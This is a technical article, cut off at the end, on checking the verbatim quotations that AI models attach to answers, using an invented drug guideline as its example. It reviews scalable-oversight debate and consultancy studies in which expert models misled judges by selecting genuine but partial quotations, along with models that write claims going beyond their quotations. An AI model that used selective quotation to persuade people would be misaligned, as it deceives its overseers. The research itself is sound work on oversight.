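Even when the model copies perfectly, a passage that appears more than once in the source can be matched to the wrong occurrence. An earlier version of LangExtract's Elixir library matched every repeated extraction to its first occurrence within a section of text. In a test on names, 32% of the exact matches pointed to a position that another extraction had already taken. After the developers switched to matching repeats in order, the positions of repeated names agreed with those from the original Python library 90.9% of the time, though both libraries could be wrong where they agree.

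The displayed words are correct in such cases, so the wrong position matters only if the system uses it, for instance to highlight the passage in context.

#### Bad boundaries

Source replacement restores words the model left out of the middle of a quotation, such as the "not" in the guideline's first sentence, but not words left off the end. If the model stops quoting the second sentence at "10 mg", the match stops there too, and the reader doesn't see the part about specialist review.

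Extending every match to the nearest sentence boundaries restores the review. It also helps with LangExtract's "lesser" matches, which mark only the opening words of an extraction. But the system then shows more text than the model selected, and it relies on the sentence splitter.

#### A claim based on the altered version

In a system that attaches quotations to claims, the model may write "The daily maximum is 50 mg" and support it with an altered quotation that also contains 50 mg. Replacing the quotation with the source text corrects the quotation but not the claim, so the reader sees a claim of 50 mg beside a quotation with the source's figure, 5 mg. Readers who trust the claim because it has a quotation attached, and don't read the quotation, will miss the contradiction.

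LangExtract links only the extracted text to the source. The model can also attach labels to that text, such as a dose's frequency, and the library's documentation tells developers to treat these labels as untrusted. For example, the model could extract "5 mg" correctly but label it "twice a day" even though the source sets a daily maximum.

The comparison that finds the match can also show whether the replacement changed a protected word. If it did, the software should withhold the claim until the model has rewritten it using the source's wording, or a separate check has confirmed it against that wording. The software should also record every replacement, because the output looks the same whether the model copies well or badly. Without a record, the developer may not notice when a new model starts altering doses.

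### Changing the conclusion when the evidence fails

OpenNovelty goes further than removing the quotation. Its model judges whether an earlier paper can refute the new paper's claim to originality, cannot refute it, or has an unclear relationship to it. If the model answers "can refute" but the software can't verify the evidence, the software changes the answer to "cannot refute" before it produces the report. Zhang and colleagues accept that this will hide some real overlaps, because they think a false accusation harms authors more than a missed overlap does.

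The principle is sound, since a conclusion shouldn't be kept without the evidence it depends on. The replacement label is more doubtful, because "cannot refute" now covers both an earlier paper that doesn't overlap and one where the model found an overlap but misquoted the paper. "Unclear" would describe the second case better, and the system already has that label.

The rule also requires quotations only when the model answers "can refute", so the software can't catch an overlap that the model wrongly dismissed. The OpenNovelty paper acknowledges that formulas convert badly from PDF. Quotations containing formulas therefore probably fail the check more often, and the system may miss more real overlaps in mathematical work. Zhang and colleagues plan to compare the system's judgements with those of experts, but haven't yet published error rates.

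The safe fallback when a quotation can't be verified depends on the subject. Suppose a model finds a warning in a drug guideline but misquotes it. A system following OpenNovelty's rule would report that the guideline contains no relevant warning, which is the more dangerous mistake. It should instead report a possible warning whose wording it couldn't verify.

### Testing the check

A developer needs to measure the threshold and the protected words on the system's own documents, because another system's sources will contain different noise.

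The developer first collects faithful quotations for the test by having the model copy passages of different lengths from the source, using the same converter and prompt as the finished system. This produces realistic differences, such as broken words, missing reference markers and changed quotation marks. A person compares the copies with the original pages and keeps only those that preserve the meaning. Random typing errors are a poor substitute because scanning software tends to confuse particular letters.

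Next, the developer makes one small harmful change to each faithful quotation. The changes should cover words that aren't on the protected list as well as words that are, or the test will only confirm that the list works for its own entries.

| Type of change | Example from the guideline |
|---|---|
| Number | "5 mg" becomes "50 mg" |
| Unit | "5 mg" becomes "5 g" |
| Negation | "should not receive" becomes "should receive" |
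| Strength | "may be raised" becomes "must be raised" |
| Comparison | "more than" becomes "less than" |
| Group | "reduced kidney function" becomes "normal kidney function" |
| Order of events | "after a specialist review" becomes "before a specialist review" |

The altered quotations should contain the same kind of noise as the faithful ones, such as misread letters. If they are otherwise perfect copies, the developer won't learn whether the checker can spot a changed dose in noisy text. The developer should also add invented quotations, and genuine ones from documents that the system isn't supposed to quote.

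The developer then chooses a threshold using some of the documents and measures the error rates on others. Abu Ahmad and colleagues chose 90% and measured its accuracy on the same 115 citations, so the measured accuracy is probably slightly higher than it would be on new citations. They recommend further tests for anyone who adapts their method.

The results should give the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate separately for each range of quotation lengths and each type of change. An average over all lengths can be misleading. For example, suppose a quotation omits the word "not" and has no other errors. With a threshold of 95% on characters, a checker rejects the quotation if the source passage is shorter than 80 characters and accepts it if the passage is longer. If half the test quotations are short and half are long, the average false acceptance rate for this change is 50%,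 but the actual rate is 0% for the short quotations and 100% for the long ones.

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. In the CiteVal audit, the 3 false rejections among 34 genuine citations are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 24%. Even if a checker accepts none of 300 altered quotations, its false acceptance rate could be as high as 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 altered quotations with no false acceptances. Software can generate the alterations, but a person should check a sample to make sure they change the meaning.

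If the system uses source replacement, the developer has to test the text that the reader would see. For each quotation, the developer records whether the displayed passage is the intended one, whether it starts and ends in the right place, and whether any attached claim still agrees with it. The test set should include documents with repeated and nearly identical sentences, because a random sample may contain few of them. Changing the model, converter or word-splitting rule can affect all of these results, so the developer should repeat the test after each change.

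## How accurate quotations can mislead

Source replacement keeps altered words out of a quotation, but the model still selects which words to show. The four answers below contain only exact text from the guideline, so they would pass the strictest verbatim check.

| Problem | What the system shows | What a reader may conclude | What the guideline adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed meaning | "receive more than 5 mg of the drug per day" | Patients should take more than 5 mg | "should not", just before |
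| Lost condition | "The limit may be raised to 10 mg" | Anyone can raise the dose | "after a specialist review", just after |
| Omitted result | The first two sentences | 10 mg is safe once a specialist agrees | Two serious bleeds, in the next sentence |
| False explanation | The first and last sentences | The limit is 5 mg because of the bleeds | The specialist exception, in between |

The omitted result matters to someone who asks whether 10 mg is safe, but not to someone who asks for the maximum dose. Comparing the quotation with the source gives the same result in both cases, because the comparison doesn't include the question.

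Omitting a sentence can imply a false explanation, even without the word "because". The guideline gives no reason for the 5 mg limit. It mentions the bleeds right after permitting 10 mg, so they read as a warning about the higher dose. If a quotation omits the sentence permitting 10 mg, the bleeds follow the 5 mg limit and look like the reason for it, especially if the user asked why the limit is 5 mg.

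### How often extracts mislead

Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, counted errors like these in news summaries made only of copied text. They ran 16 summarisation systems on 100 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, producing 1,600 summaries. Most of the systems copied whole sentences, and all the summaries kept the copied text in its original order.

Four annotators, including two of the researchers, spent about three months looking for five types of error. Two annotators labelled each summary independently and then discussed their differences.

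| Error type | What goes wrong | Summaries affected |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A word such as "he" or "that" refers to something different than in the article | 63 (3.9%) |
| Incomplete coreference | Such a word has nothing clear to refer to | 247 (15.4%) |
| Incorrect discourse | A linking word such as "but", or part of a sentence, connects to the wrong text | 18 (1.1%) |
| Incomplete discourse | A linking word or part of a sentence lacks the text it needs | 171 (10.7%) |
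| Other misleading information | The selection gives a wrong impression in some other way | 79 (4.9%) |

In total, 484 summaries (30.3%) had at least one of these errors.

One of the articles says that most people who try to climb Mount Everest fail, that climbers leave thousands of pounds of rubbish behind, and that this is why an Indian army team will go up to collect it. A system left out the rubbish but kept the sentence beginning "That's why", so in its summary the army seems to be going because most climbers fail. This error is an incorrect coreference. Another system joined "More than 200 climbers have died" to "to clean up the trash", as if they had died collecting rubbish, which is an example of incorrect discourse. The paper's example of other misleading information is a summary of an article about a steak-eating contest, which could make readers think that the football players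 and wrestlers won, when the winner was a 124-pound mother of four.

The share of summaries that would give readers a false belief is lower than 30.3%. Most of the errors are incomplete references or connections, and a summary that opens with "But", for example, is more likely to puzzle readers than deceive them. At most 81 summaries (5.1%) had one of the two "incorrect" errors, which make a summary convey something that the article doesn't.

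However, the count also misses some errors. Zhang and colleagues ignored false connections between whole sentences unless a linking word signalled them. The guideline's false explanation has no linking word, so it could count only as other misleading information, and only if both annotators found it misleading. They often disagreed about this type. Of the 149 summaries that at least one annotator called misleading, both called only 79 misleading. The researchers also assumed that a copied sentence or clause can't misstate who did what. This assumption fails for a system that can start a quotation anywhere, as "receive more than 5 mg" shows.

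The 16 systems predate current language models, so the 30.3% doesn't apply to a system built today. *StrucSum* (2025) tested extracts chosen by a newer model, GPT-4o-mini, but scored them automatically instead of counting errors by hand. Current models probably leave fewer stray pronouns because they're better at following a text, but they could still omit the bleeds.

#### Automatic detection

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether existing software could find the errors their annotators had found. They measured the correlation between each automatic score and the number of error types in a summary. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means none.

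| Automatic measure | Correlation with the annotators |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | −0.04 |
| DAE | 0.05 |
| FactCC | 0.11 |
| QuestEval | 0.17 |
| BERTScore | 0.37 |
| ExtEval | 0.54 |

FactCC's poor result isn't surprising, because its developers trained it on examples in which every copied sentence counts as faithful. ExtEval, the researchers' own measure, checks for pronouns whose meaning has changed or become unclear, linking words without the neighbouring sentence they need, and differences in tone between the summary and the article. Its lists of pronouns and linking words contain only terms common in these summaries, so it may do worse on other texts.

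ExtEval found 28 of 60 incorrect coreferences and raised four false alarms. For other misleading information, its scores had a correlation of only 0.04 with the annotators' judgments. A developer could therefore use such software to catch some pronouns that refer to the wrong thing, but not to detect that an answer leaves out the bleeds.

A language model can look for omissions, but only if it has the source. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), who work at a company called Hosho, had three models of very different prices look for errors in generated text. On one benchmark, where 0.5 is chance, the models scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. They tested for ordinary errors rather than misleading extracts, but a model can't notice a missing condition without the source either.

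In another test, Kumar and colleagues gave the model only the most relevant 11% of the source, and it found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text. Using less text saves money, but it could be risky for quotations. The most relevant part is the text closest to the statement being checked, and an exception in another chapter may share few words with that statement.

### Judges who saw only verified quotations

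Choosing which sentence to quote can have a large effect even without commentary. Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, trained a small model to pick the sentence in a passage that best supported a given answer. People then answered four-option questions from the RACE reading test without seeing the passage.

| Answer the model had to support | People who chose it with no sentence | People who chose it after reading the sentence |
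|---|---|---|
| Right | 52.5% | 74.6% |
| Wrong | 15.8% | 31.1% |

The right answer was easier to support, but one true sentence still almost doubled the share of people who chose a particular wrong answer.

Later experiments in scalable oversight added arguments to the quotations. This field studies how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A judge chooses between two answers to a question about a short story, but can't read the story. In a debate, two experts who have the story argue for opposite answers. In a consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. The experts can quote the story, and software marks the exact quotations so the judge knows they're genuine.

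*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human judges, with either people or GPT-4 as the experts. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4-Turbo as the expert and tested both human and model judges.

| Study | Experts | Judges | Accuracy in consultancy | Accuracy in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
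| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language model | 54% | 76% |

Verified quotations alone did little to help the model judge, which was right 54% of the time in consultancies and 48% of the time with no expert. Human judges did better, but people arguing for a wrong answer still deceived them in 40% of consultancies. These consultants quoted more of the story in each round than the human debaters did, so more genuine text didn't make the judges more accurate.

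Most of the mistakes came from what the experts left out. Khan and colleagues read every case in which a human judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant. Judges could ask for contrary passages, but if none appeared, they couldn't tell whether the story contained none or the consultant was withholding them. In 67% of the mistaken debates, the expert with the right answer had chosen poor quotations.

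Khan and colleagues found that verified quotations helped a model judge. They compared transcripts with only arguments, only quotations, and both. The judge was least accurate with only arguments, because an expert could invent events. It was most accurate with only quotations, well above the usual combination of the two. This favours quotation-only systems over those that let the model explain its evidence. However, model judges sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified, even when instructed not to, so a system should remove such quotations rather than label them.

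Khan and colleagues found that making the expert more persuasive made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that training models to win debates raised judges' accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants to persuade produced no such gain. Most quotation systems resemble a consultancy, because one model selects all the evidence. Training that model on users' approval could make its selections more convincing without making them fairer.

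These results come from 2023 and 2024 models and from fiction, where judges had no prior knowledge to draw on. They also don't show how much debate helps beyond letting the judge read more of the story. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) points out that a judge with no expert sees less information than a debate judge, so comparing the two is unfair. The comparison with consultancy is fairer, and Khan and colleagues gave both settings the same word limit. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the results don't measure selective quotation from a hidden source.

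### Remedies

Several display and search rules can make quotations less misleading. The table shows how four of them would affect the answers from the guideline. "Context" means showing the complete sentence and one sentence on either side.

| Remedy | Reversed meaning | Lost condition | Omitted result | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | Fixed | Fixed | Remains | Remains |
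| Context | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Less likely |
| Marked gaps | Remains | Remains | Remains | Less likely |
| Search for contrary passages | Fixed if found | May remain | Fixed if found | Remains |

#### Whole sentences and context

Two of the systems in *Extractive is not Faithful* provide a rough test of whether copying whole sentences misleads less than copying parts of them. Both chose text that matched a human-written summary as closely as possible. The one that copied whole sentences averaged 0.63 types of error per summary, and the one that could copy parts of sentences averaged 1.04. A third system took the first three sentences of every article and averaged 0.05. Consecutive sentences have no misleading joins, and the start of an article rarely depends on earlier text.

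The opening of a document seldom answers a specific question, and even an unbroken passage from the middle can start with "That's why" and omit the reason. Quoting whole sentences doesn't help if a guideline puts the condition in a separate sentence, such as "This requires a specialist review."

Showing the neighbouring sentences would solve that problem but make answers longer. For the guideline's second sentence, the reader would get 45 words instead of 12. A system can keep the answer short by highlighting the quotation within its context, or by letting the reader click to see the context. Requiring a click is risky when a condition is essential, because some readers won't click.

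In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave participants 90 seconds to answer a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. Some had only the story, while others also had short quotations supporting each of two answers and could click on a quotation to see it in place. The quotations made participants more accurate and cut the median time from 69 to 54 seconds. The experiment didn't include quotations without the surrounding text, so it doesn't show how much that context contributed.

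The model that chooses the quotations can also use context. In *StrucSum*, showing GPT-4o-mini each sentence with related sentences improved the automatic scores of its extracts. One of those scores was FactCC, which barely agreed with human annotators in the 2022 study, so the improvement is weak evidence that the extracts would mislead readers less often.

A developer can give a quotation's section title and any statement of which patients the section covers, but these will not include exceptions stated several chapters away, which the developer has to find by searching.

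#### Pronouns and gaps

Software can replace an unclear pronoun with the name it refers to. Zhang and colleagues used a simple program to do this for the 28 incorrect coreferences that ExtEval had found, and it fixed 16. A current language model would probably do better. But the result is no longer verbatim, and a wrong name is worse than an unclear pronoun. The system should put the inserted words in square brackets and check that they occur in the source. Showing the previous sentence often makes the reference clear without changing the quotation. None of the four misleading guideline answers depends on a pronoun, so replacing pronouns wouldn't fix them.

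The software can easily mark gaps because it already has the position of each passage. An ellipsis between the guideline's first and last sentences would show that they weren't adjacent, but not whether the missing text mattered. For a gap this short, showing the missing sentence is better than marking the gap.

A mark at the end of a quotation is even less useful, because almost every quotation has more text after it and readers would learn to ignore the mark. The order of passages also matters. Michael and colleagues showed judges a separate list of all the quotations in story order, to help them see how the pieces fitted together. A system that ranks passages by relevance could offer a similar list.

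#### Searching for contrary passages

A second search can look for passages that count against the first answer. If the first search finds that a specialist may raise the limit to 10 mg, the second could look for evidence that 10 mg is dangerous and find the bleeds. The second search should cover the whole source again, because the passages from the first may not include the contrary evidence.

The debate experiments give some support for this, since adding an opponent raised human judges' accuracy by about 10 percentage points in two of three comparisons. But an opponent in a debate also criticises arguments, which a second search doesn't do. Opposing arguments don't always help, either. In their 90-second experiment, Parrish and colleagues found no clear benefit from adding arguments for both answers to the quotations. A follow-up paper, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard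 Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counterarguments and still found no improvement.

The second search requires extra model calls and can also mislead. If the system must always show a contrary passage, it may give a wrong answer the kind of support that nearly doubled the popularity of wrong answers in the RACE experiment, so the search must be able to return nothing. The search also can't correct the false explanation of the 5 mg limit, because the guideline gives no reason for the limit and so has no sentence that contradicts the explanation.

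#### Abstention

A system can decline to answer when it isn't confident enough that its quotations give a fair picture. In one of the debate settings tested by Khan and colleagues, discarding human judgements with a confidence below 75% left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy from 88% to 94%. At those rates, a system would avoid about 8 wrong answers per 100 questions but also withhold about 27 right ones. That may be a good trade for questions about drug doses, but not for a general search tool.

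The benefit of abstaining depends on how well confidence reflects accuracy. Those human judges tended to be underconfident, while the model judges were overconfident, so the same cut-off would work less well in an automatic system. Human judges can also be overconfident. In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time. Abstaining doesn't help when a misleading selection leaves the judge confident. When a system abstains, it can still link to the relevant section so the user can read the complete text.

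## When the claim says more than the quotation

When a model writes a claim in its own words and attaches a quotation, a verbatim check covers only the quotation. The model might write "Patients with reduced kidney function can take up to 5 mg a day with food" and attach the guideline's first sentence as evidence. The quotation is exact and complete, but the guideline doesn't mention food. The model can paraphrase the source as freely as before, and the genuine quotation may make the paraphrase more convincing.

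### A test on clinical guidelines

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang and colleagues measured how often quotations don't fully support the claims they accompany. They had GPT-4o-mini write 222 questions about four American guidelines, on high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of heart disease. It wrote three questions for each of 74 subsections, one asking for a fact, one about a particular patient, and one about how to discuss the subject with a patient. Two clinicians reviewed an earlier set of 135 questions made with the same prompts. One approved them all, and the other suggested rewording five.

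All fourteen models received the same guideline sections for each question, so retrieval couldn't favour any of them. The prompt told them to answer in two or three short sentences and to follow each claim with the name of a section and a short quotation from it. The evaluation then had four steps:

1. Software splits the answer into sentences, and a language model picks out those that make a clinical claim.
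2. Software checks whether each claim has a quotation. A quotation counts only for the nearest claim before it.
3. Software checks whether the quotation occurs in the section that the model named.
4. A language model judges whether the verified quotations support the whole claim.

In the third step, a quotation passes if it matches exactly or after normalisation, which here includes removing reference markers and table formatting. A quotation containing an ellipsis also passes if the pieces on either side appear in the section in the same order. This step uses no similarity threshold.

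The ellipsis rule has a gap. The software ignores any piece shorter than ten characters if at least two longer pieces remain. For the drug guideline, the rule as described would accept "The limit may be raised to … 50 mg … after a specialist review", because "50 mg" is too short to check. It would also accept "Patients with reduced kidney function should … receive more than 5 mg of the drug per day", because it doesn't limit what an ellipsis can skip. This hardly affects the study's results, since matches under this rule made up 7.3% of GPT-4.1-mini's quotations and at most 2.1% of any other model's. A developer who uses the rule should check the short pieces too, and limit what an ellipsis can skip.

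In the table, the first column of figures is a share of each model's quotations, and the other two are shares of its claims.

| Model | Quotations that passed the check | Claims with a verified quotation | Claims fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.2% | 97.6% | 72.0% |
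| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 99.7% | 99.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 96.5% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.8% | 97.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.9% | 94.5% | 36.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.6% | 90.2% | 36.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.1% | 97.9% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.0% | 56.5% | 24.9% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 78.8% | 55.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 66.2% | 36.3% | 13.2% |

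The three models at the bottom are small and often miscopied quotations or left claims without one. GPT-4.1-mini tended to put all its quotations at the end of the answer, so most of its claims were counted as having no quotation. If each quotation could count for up to five earlier claims, the share of its claims with any quotation would rise from 49.6% to 86.3%, but a reader would then have to work out which quotation belonged to which claim.

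The other eleven models nearly always copy accurately, yet the share of their claims that the quotations fully support ranges from 33.1% to 78.3%. All 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed the verbatim check. GPT-5.4's quotations failed slightly more often, but they fully supported about twice as large a share of its claims. A high verbatim rate is therefore poor evidence that readers can confirm an answer from its quotations.

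### Additions and overstatements

Zhang and colleagues sorted the shortfalls into four types. The examples below apply their definitions to the drug guideline, but the last quotation is invented. The percentages are for all fourteen models combined.

| Type | Quotation | Claim | Share of shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | "The limit may be raised to 10 mg after a specialist review." | After two weeks, a specialist may raise the limit to 10 mg. | 86.6% |
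| Strength inflation | The same sentence | A specialist should raise the limit to 10 mg. | 9.3% |
| Scope inflation | The guideline's first sentence | No patient should receive more than 5 mg per day. | 3.7% |
| Causal upgrade | "Higher doses were associated with bleeds." | Higher doses cause bleeds. | 0.4% |

In the paper's example of an addition, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, "started from 12 weeks' gestation", to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. The attached quotation gives the dose and the purpose but not the starting week. The week may well be right, but a reader can't confirm it from the quotation, and one who sees that the dose matches may assume that the rest does too.

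The quotation also starts mid-sentence, at "should be counseled", so it doesn't show which patients the advice is for. The judging model was told not to penalise a claim for going beyond its quotation by relying on details in the question. That is reasonable for judging the claim, but a clinician would still need to open the guideline to check whether the advice covers this patient.

Causal upgrades look rare partly because the judge could use that label only if the quotation itself mentioned an association. The claim "10 mg of the drug caused serious bleeds in two of 40 patients" goes beyond the guideline's trial result, but it would count as an addition because the trial sentence doesn't mention an association.

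Only two of the 7,049 claims with a verified quotation were outright contradictions, and nearly all the rest had at least partial support. Counting partial support as success raises Claude Opus 5's score from 37.1% to 97.7%, so a developer who reads that a system's claims are "supported" needs to know whether that includes partial support.

### Where the missing evidence was

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the guidelines contained the evidence that the quotations lacked. For each partly supported claim with an addition, they gave a language model the question, the claim and every section the first model had read. The model had to copy passages that supported the whole claim, and software ran the verbatim check on them. For Claude Opus 5, this search found evidence for 316 of 345 claims, which would raise its share of supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%. GPT-5-mini reached 92.8%,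 the highest of the fourteen models.

In most of the additions, the first model therefore seems to have reported the guidelines accurately but quoted too little of the text. The 85.1% may be somewhat too high, because the model that found the passages also judged them sufficient, and no one checked those judgments separately. The test also can't show whether the first model took the facts from the guidelines or remembered them from training.

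Long claims were harder to support. The next table covers only claims with a verified quotation.

| Length of claim | Claude Opus 5: claims | Claude Opus 5: fully supported | GPT-5.4: claims | GPT-5.4: fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 words | 108 | 59.3% | 195 | 81.0% |
| 25 to 34 words | 202 | 42.6% | 178 | 76.4% |
| 35 words or more | 335 | 28.1% | 154 | 72.1% |

Claude Opus 5's success rate here was 38%, and GPT-5.4's was 77%. Claim length explains only about a sixth of that gap. Over half of Claude Opus 5's claims had at least 35 words, but if it had written GPT-5.4's mix of lengths and kept its own success rate at each length, its overall rate would have been about 45%. Claude Opus 5 also attached slightly more verified quotation to each claim, about 285 characters compared with about 260 for GPT-5.4.

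The prompt mattered more. The original wording called for "a SHORT verbatim passage", which some models may have taken too literally. When the researchers instead called for a passage that "supports EVERY point the claim makes", quotations became about a quarter longer and full support rose for thirteen of the fourteen models. It rose from 78.3% to 88.6% for GPT-5-mini and from 37.1% to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5. It fell from 13.2% to 8.3% for GPT-4.1-mini, because that model attached verified quotations to fewer claims.

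Some of Claude Opus 5's improvement may be chance. Three runs with the original prompt gave 37.1%, 43.4% and 43.2%, and the comparison uses the lowest. Measured against their average, the gain is about 13 points rather than 17. That is still a large gain from changing one instruction, and it was the easiest improvement in the study to make.

### Judging support with another model

All the support figures depend on one judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. To check it, two of the researchers labelled 70 claims by hand without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with it on 91.4% and 88.6% of the claims, and with each other on 91.4%. Both confirmed all 30 of its "fully supported" verdicts. Of the 30 claims it rated partially supported, one researcher considered four fully supported and the other five. The judge was therefore slightly stricter than the researchers. If it was equally strict with Claude Opus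 5, the model's true rate of fully supported claims would be about 45–47% rather than 37.1%.

Other judges gave different results for the same claims and quotations:

| Judge | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37.8% | 76.9% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.9% | 76.3% | 67.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 29.6% | 64.1% | 53.6% |

(These are shares of claims with a verified quotation, so they differ slightly from the shares of all claims.)

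A string search gives the same result every time, and a developer can trace each error to a rule or to the text. A model judging whether a quotation supports a claim has to interpret both, so the verdict can change with the model, the instructions or the run. Zhang and colleagues therefore took the majority of three verdicts on every claim. A developer can only estimate the judge's error rate from a sample, and even if all 30 verdicts in a sample are confirmed, one in ten of the judge's approvals could still be wrong.

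DeepSeek-V4-Flash also chose the guideline sections, picked out the claims, searched for missing evidence and competed as one of the fourteen models. It doesn't seem to have favoured its own answers as a judge, since it ranked itself seventh, while GPT-5-mini ranked it seventh and Grok 4.3 sixth. Its effect on the earlier steps is unknown. Answers were also unusually easy to support, because each question came from a passage in the guidelines. With real questions that the guidelines don't fully answer, models might add more of their own.

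Support also doesn't make a claim clinically correct. One of the four guidelines dates from 2019, so a claim it fully supports could be out of date. A claim could also be good advice even if its quotation is too short to support it.

#### Similarity is not support

Comparing the embeddings of the claim and the quotation takes less work, but it can favour the wrong quotation. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) tests FullCite, which attaches a document name and a verbatim quotation to each claim. In one version, software replaces a nearly verbatim quotation with the most similar text in the source. With the small model Qwen3-8B on a set of general-knowledge questions, this raised the overlap with the expected evidence from 12.8 out of 100 with prompting alone to 61.9. But the similarity between claims and quotations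 fell from 56.6 to 52.2, so a developer who relied on similarity would have picked the worse version.

Yeginbergen and colleagues point out that a model writes the claim and the quotation together, which probably makes them similar whether or not the quotation establishes the claim. They also found that, at first, models often answered yes-or-no questions without a quotation. A judge that sees only pairs of claims and quotations will miss those answers, so software has to count claims without quotations separately.

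#### More judges, similar errors

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate procedure on 300 real-world claims. One model looks for evidence about a claim, and another looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications. Both must quote what they find. Software checks the quotations, an auditing model judges what each one establishes, and fixed rules turn those judgements into a verdict. The auditor doesn't see what the proposing model thought the quotation showed, because an earlier assessment can sway its judgement.

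The procedure reached a verdict on about half the claims, and 77–81% of those verdicts were correct, whichever models filled the roles. Auditors that were larger or from a different developer did no better. With the smallest model in every role, 78% of verdicts were correct, compared with 75% when that model judged the evidence in a single step. When the researchers left only passages written for other claims, the systems they tested still reached a verdict on 7–14% of the claims.

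These models had 9 to 31 billion parameters and ran with their reasoning mode off, so stronger ones might do better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a second judge will catch the first one's mistakes. In an earlier comparison by Pavlíček and colleagues, with one model in every role, the procedure gave 22 wrong verdicts in one set of claims, and the single-step judge had got all 22 of those claims wrong too. A correct verdict can also rest on bad evidence. In the same set, the procedure corrected three of the single judge's verdicts, but two of those corrections relied on faulty reasoning.

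### Training models to copy more

Another approach is to train the model to use more of the source's words in its answer and paraphrase less. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, first compared six models' answers to 839 questions. The models that copied more from the supplied text made fewer statements that conflicted with it or went beyond it. Six models are too few to show that copying caused this, so the researchers then tried to increase copying.

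They started with three prompting methods. In the strictest, the model extracts relevant sentences and chooses only their order, while software checks each sentence against the source with a similarity threshold of 0.95. Another adds linking sentences of up to 15 words. In the loosest, one model writes an answer and another reviews it, for up to five rounds, until the answer contains enough copied text.

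The linking sentences were supposed to add no facts, but they made answers worse for three of the four models tested. A judging model compared pairs of answers for altered information and false connections, and the researchers converted the results into chess-style ratings. With DeepSeek-V3, the strictest method averaged 1,573 and the version with linking sentences averaged 1,390. On the usual chess scale, that gap means the stricter answers would win about three in four comparisons.

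For training, Long and colleagues generated six responses to each of 365 questions, three with these methods and three with more ordinary prompts. They filtered and ranked the responses automatically, then trained small models to prefer the best high-copying response to the others. Where a dataset supplied the correct answer, they added it to the end of the preferred response and added wrong answers to the other high-copying responses. Without this step, much of the improvement disappeared, so copying alone doesn't explain the results.

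The trained models scored 89.3–92.8% on FaithEval, which uses passages containing false statements and counts an answer as correct if it follows the passage. That was 12 to 25 points better than the best competing method for each model. About two thirds of the training questions came from FaithEval, but the researchers left those questions out of the test. ConFiQA, a similar test, supplied no training questions, and one of the models scored 5 to 9 points higher on it than the best other method that hadn't trained on it. High scores are useful for a system that must report what a guideline contains, but they also mean the model will repeat the guideline's mistakes.

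Training helped much less when the evidence was unclear. It raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 75.5% to 86.9% on biomedical questions that experts had found easy to settle, but only from 48.9% to 51.3% on questions where the experts had first disagreed. Another model's accuracy on those harder questions fell slightly. Long and colleagues suggest that in such cases there may be no passage that settles the question. A model then has to interpret the text, and its claim can easily go beyond the evidence.

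Even after training, the model wrote part of each answer itself. In a typical answer from Llama-3-8B, 84% of the tokens belonged to copied fragments, compared with 55% for an ordinary prompt. A typical answer had 126 tokens, so about 20 were the model's own, which is enough to add a condition or a causal link. A reader can't tell which words the model copied unless software finds and marks them. The system therefore still needs a verbatim check, although Long and colleagues argue that copied text is direct evidence of faithfulness and needs no separate attribution.

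A related method doesn't require a supplied document. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2025) trained models to quote trusted documents from their original training data, which increased verbatim quotation by up to 130%. They also built a fast tool to check text against those documents. The method could make ordinary answers easier to verify, but it doesn't require the model to quote a source for any particular claim.

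### Choosing a remedy

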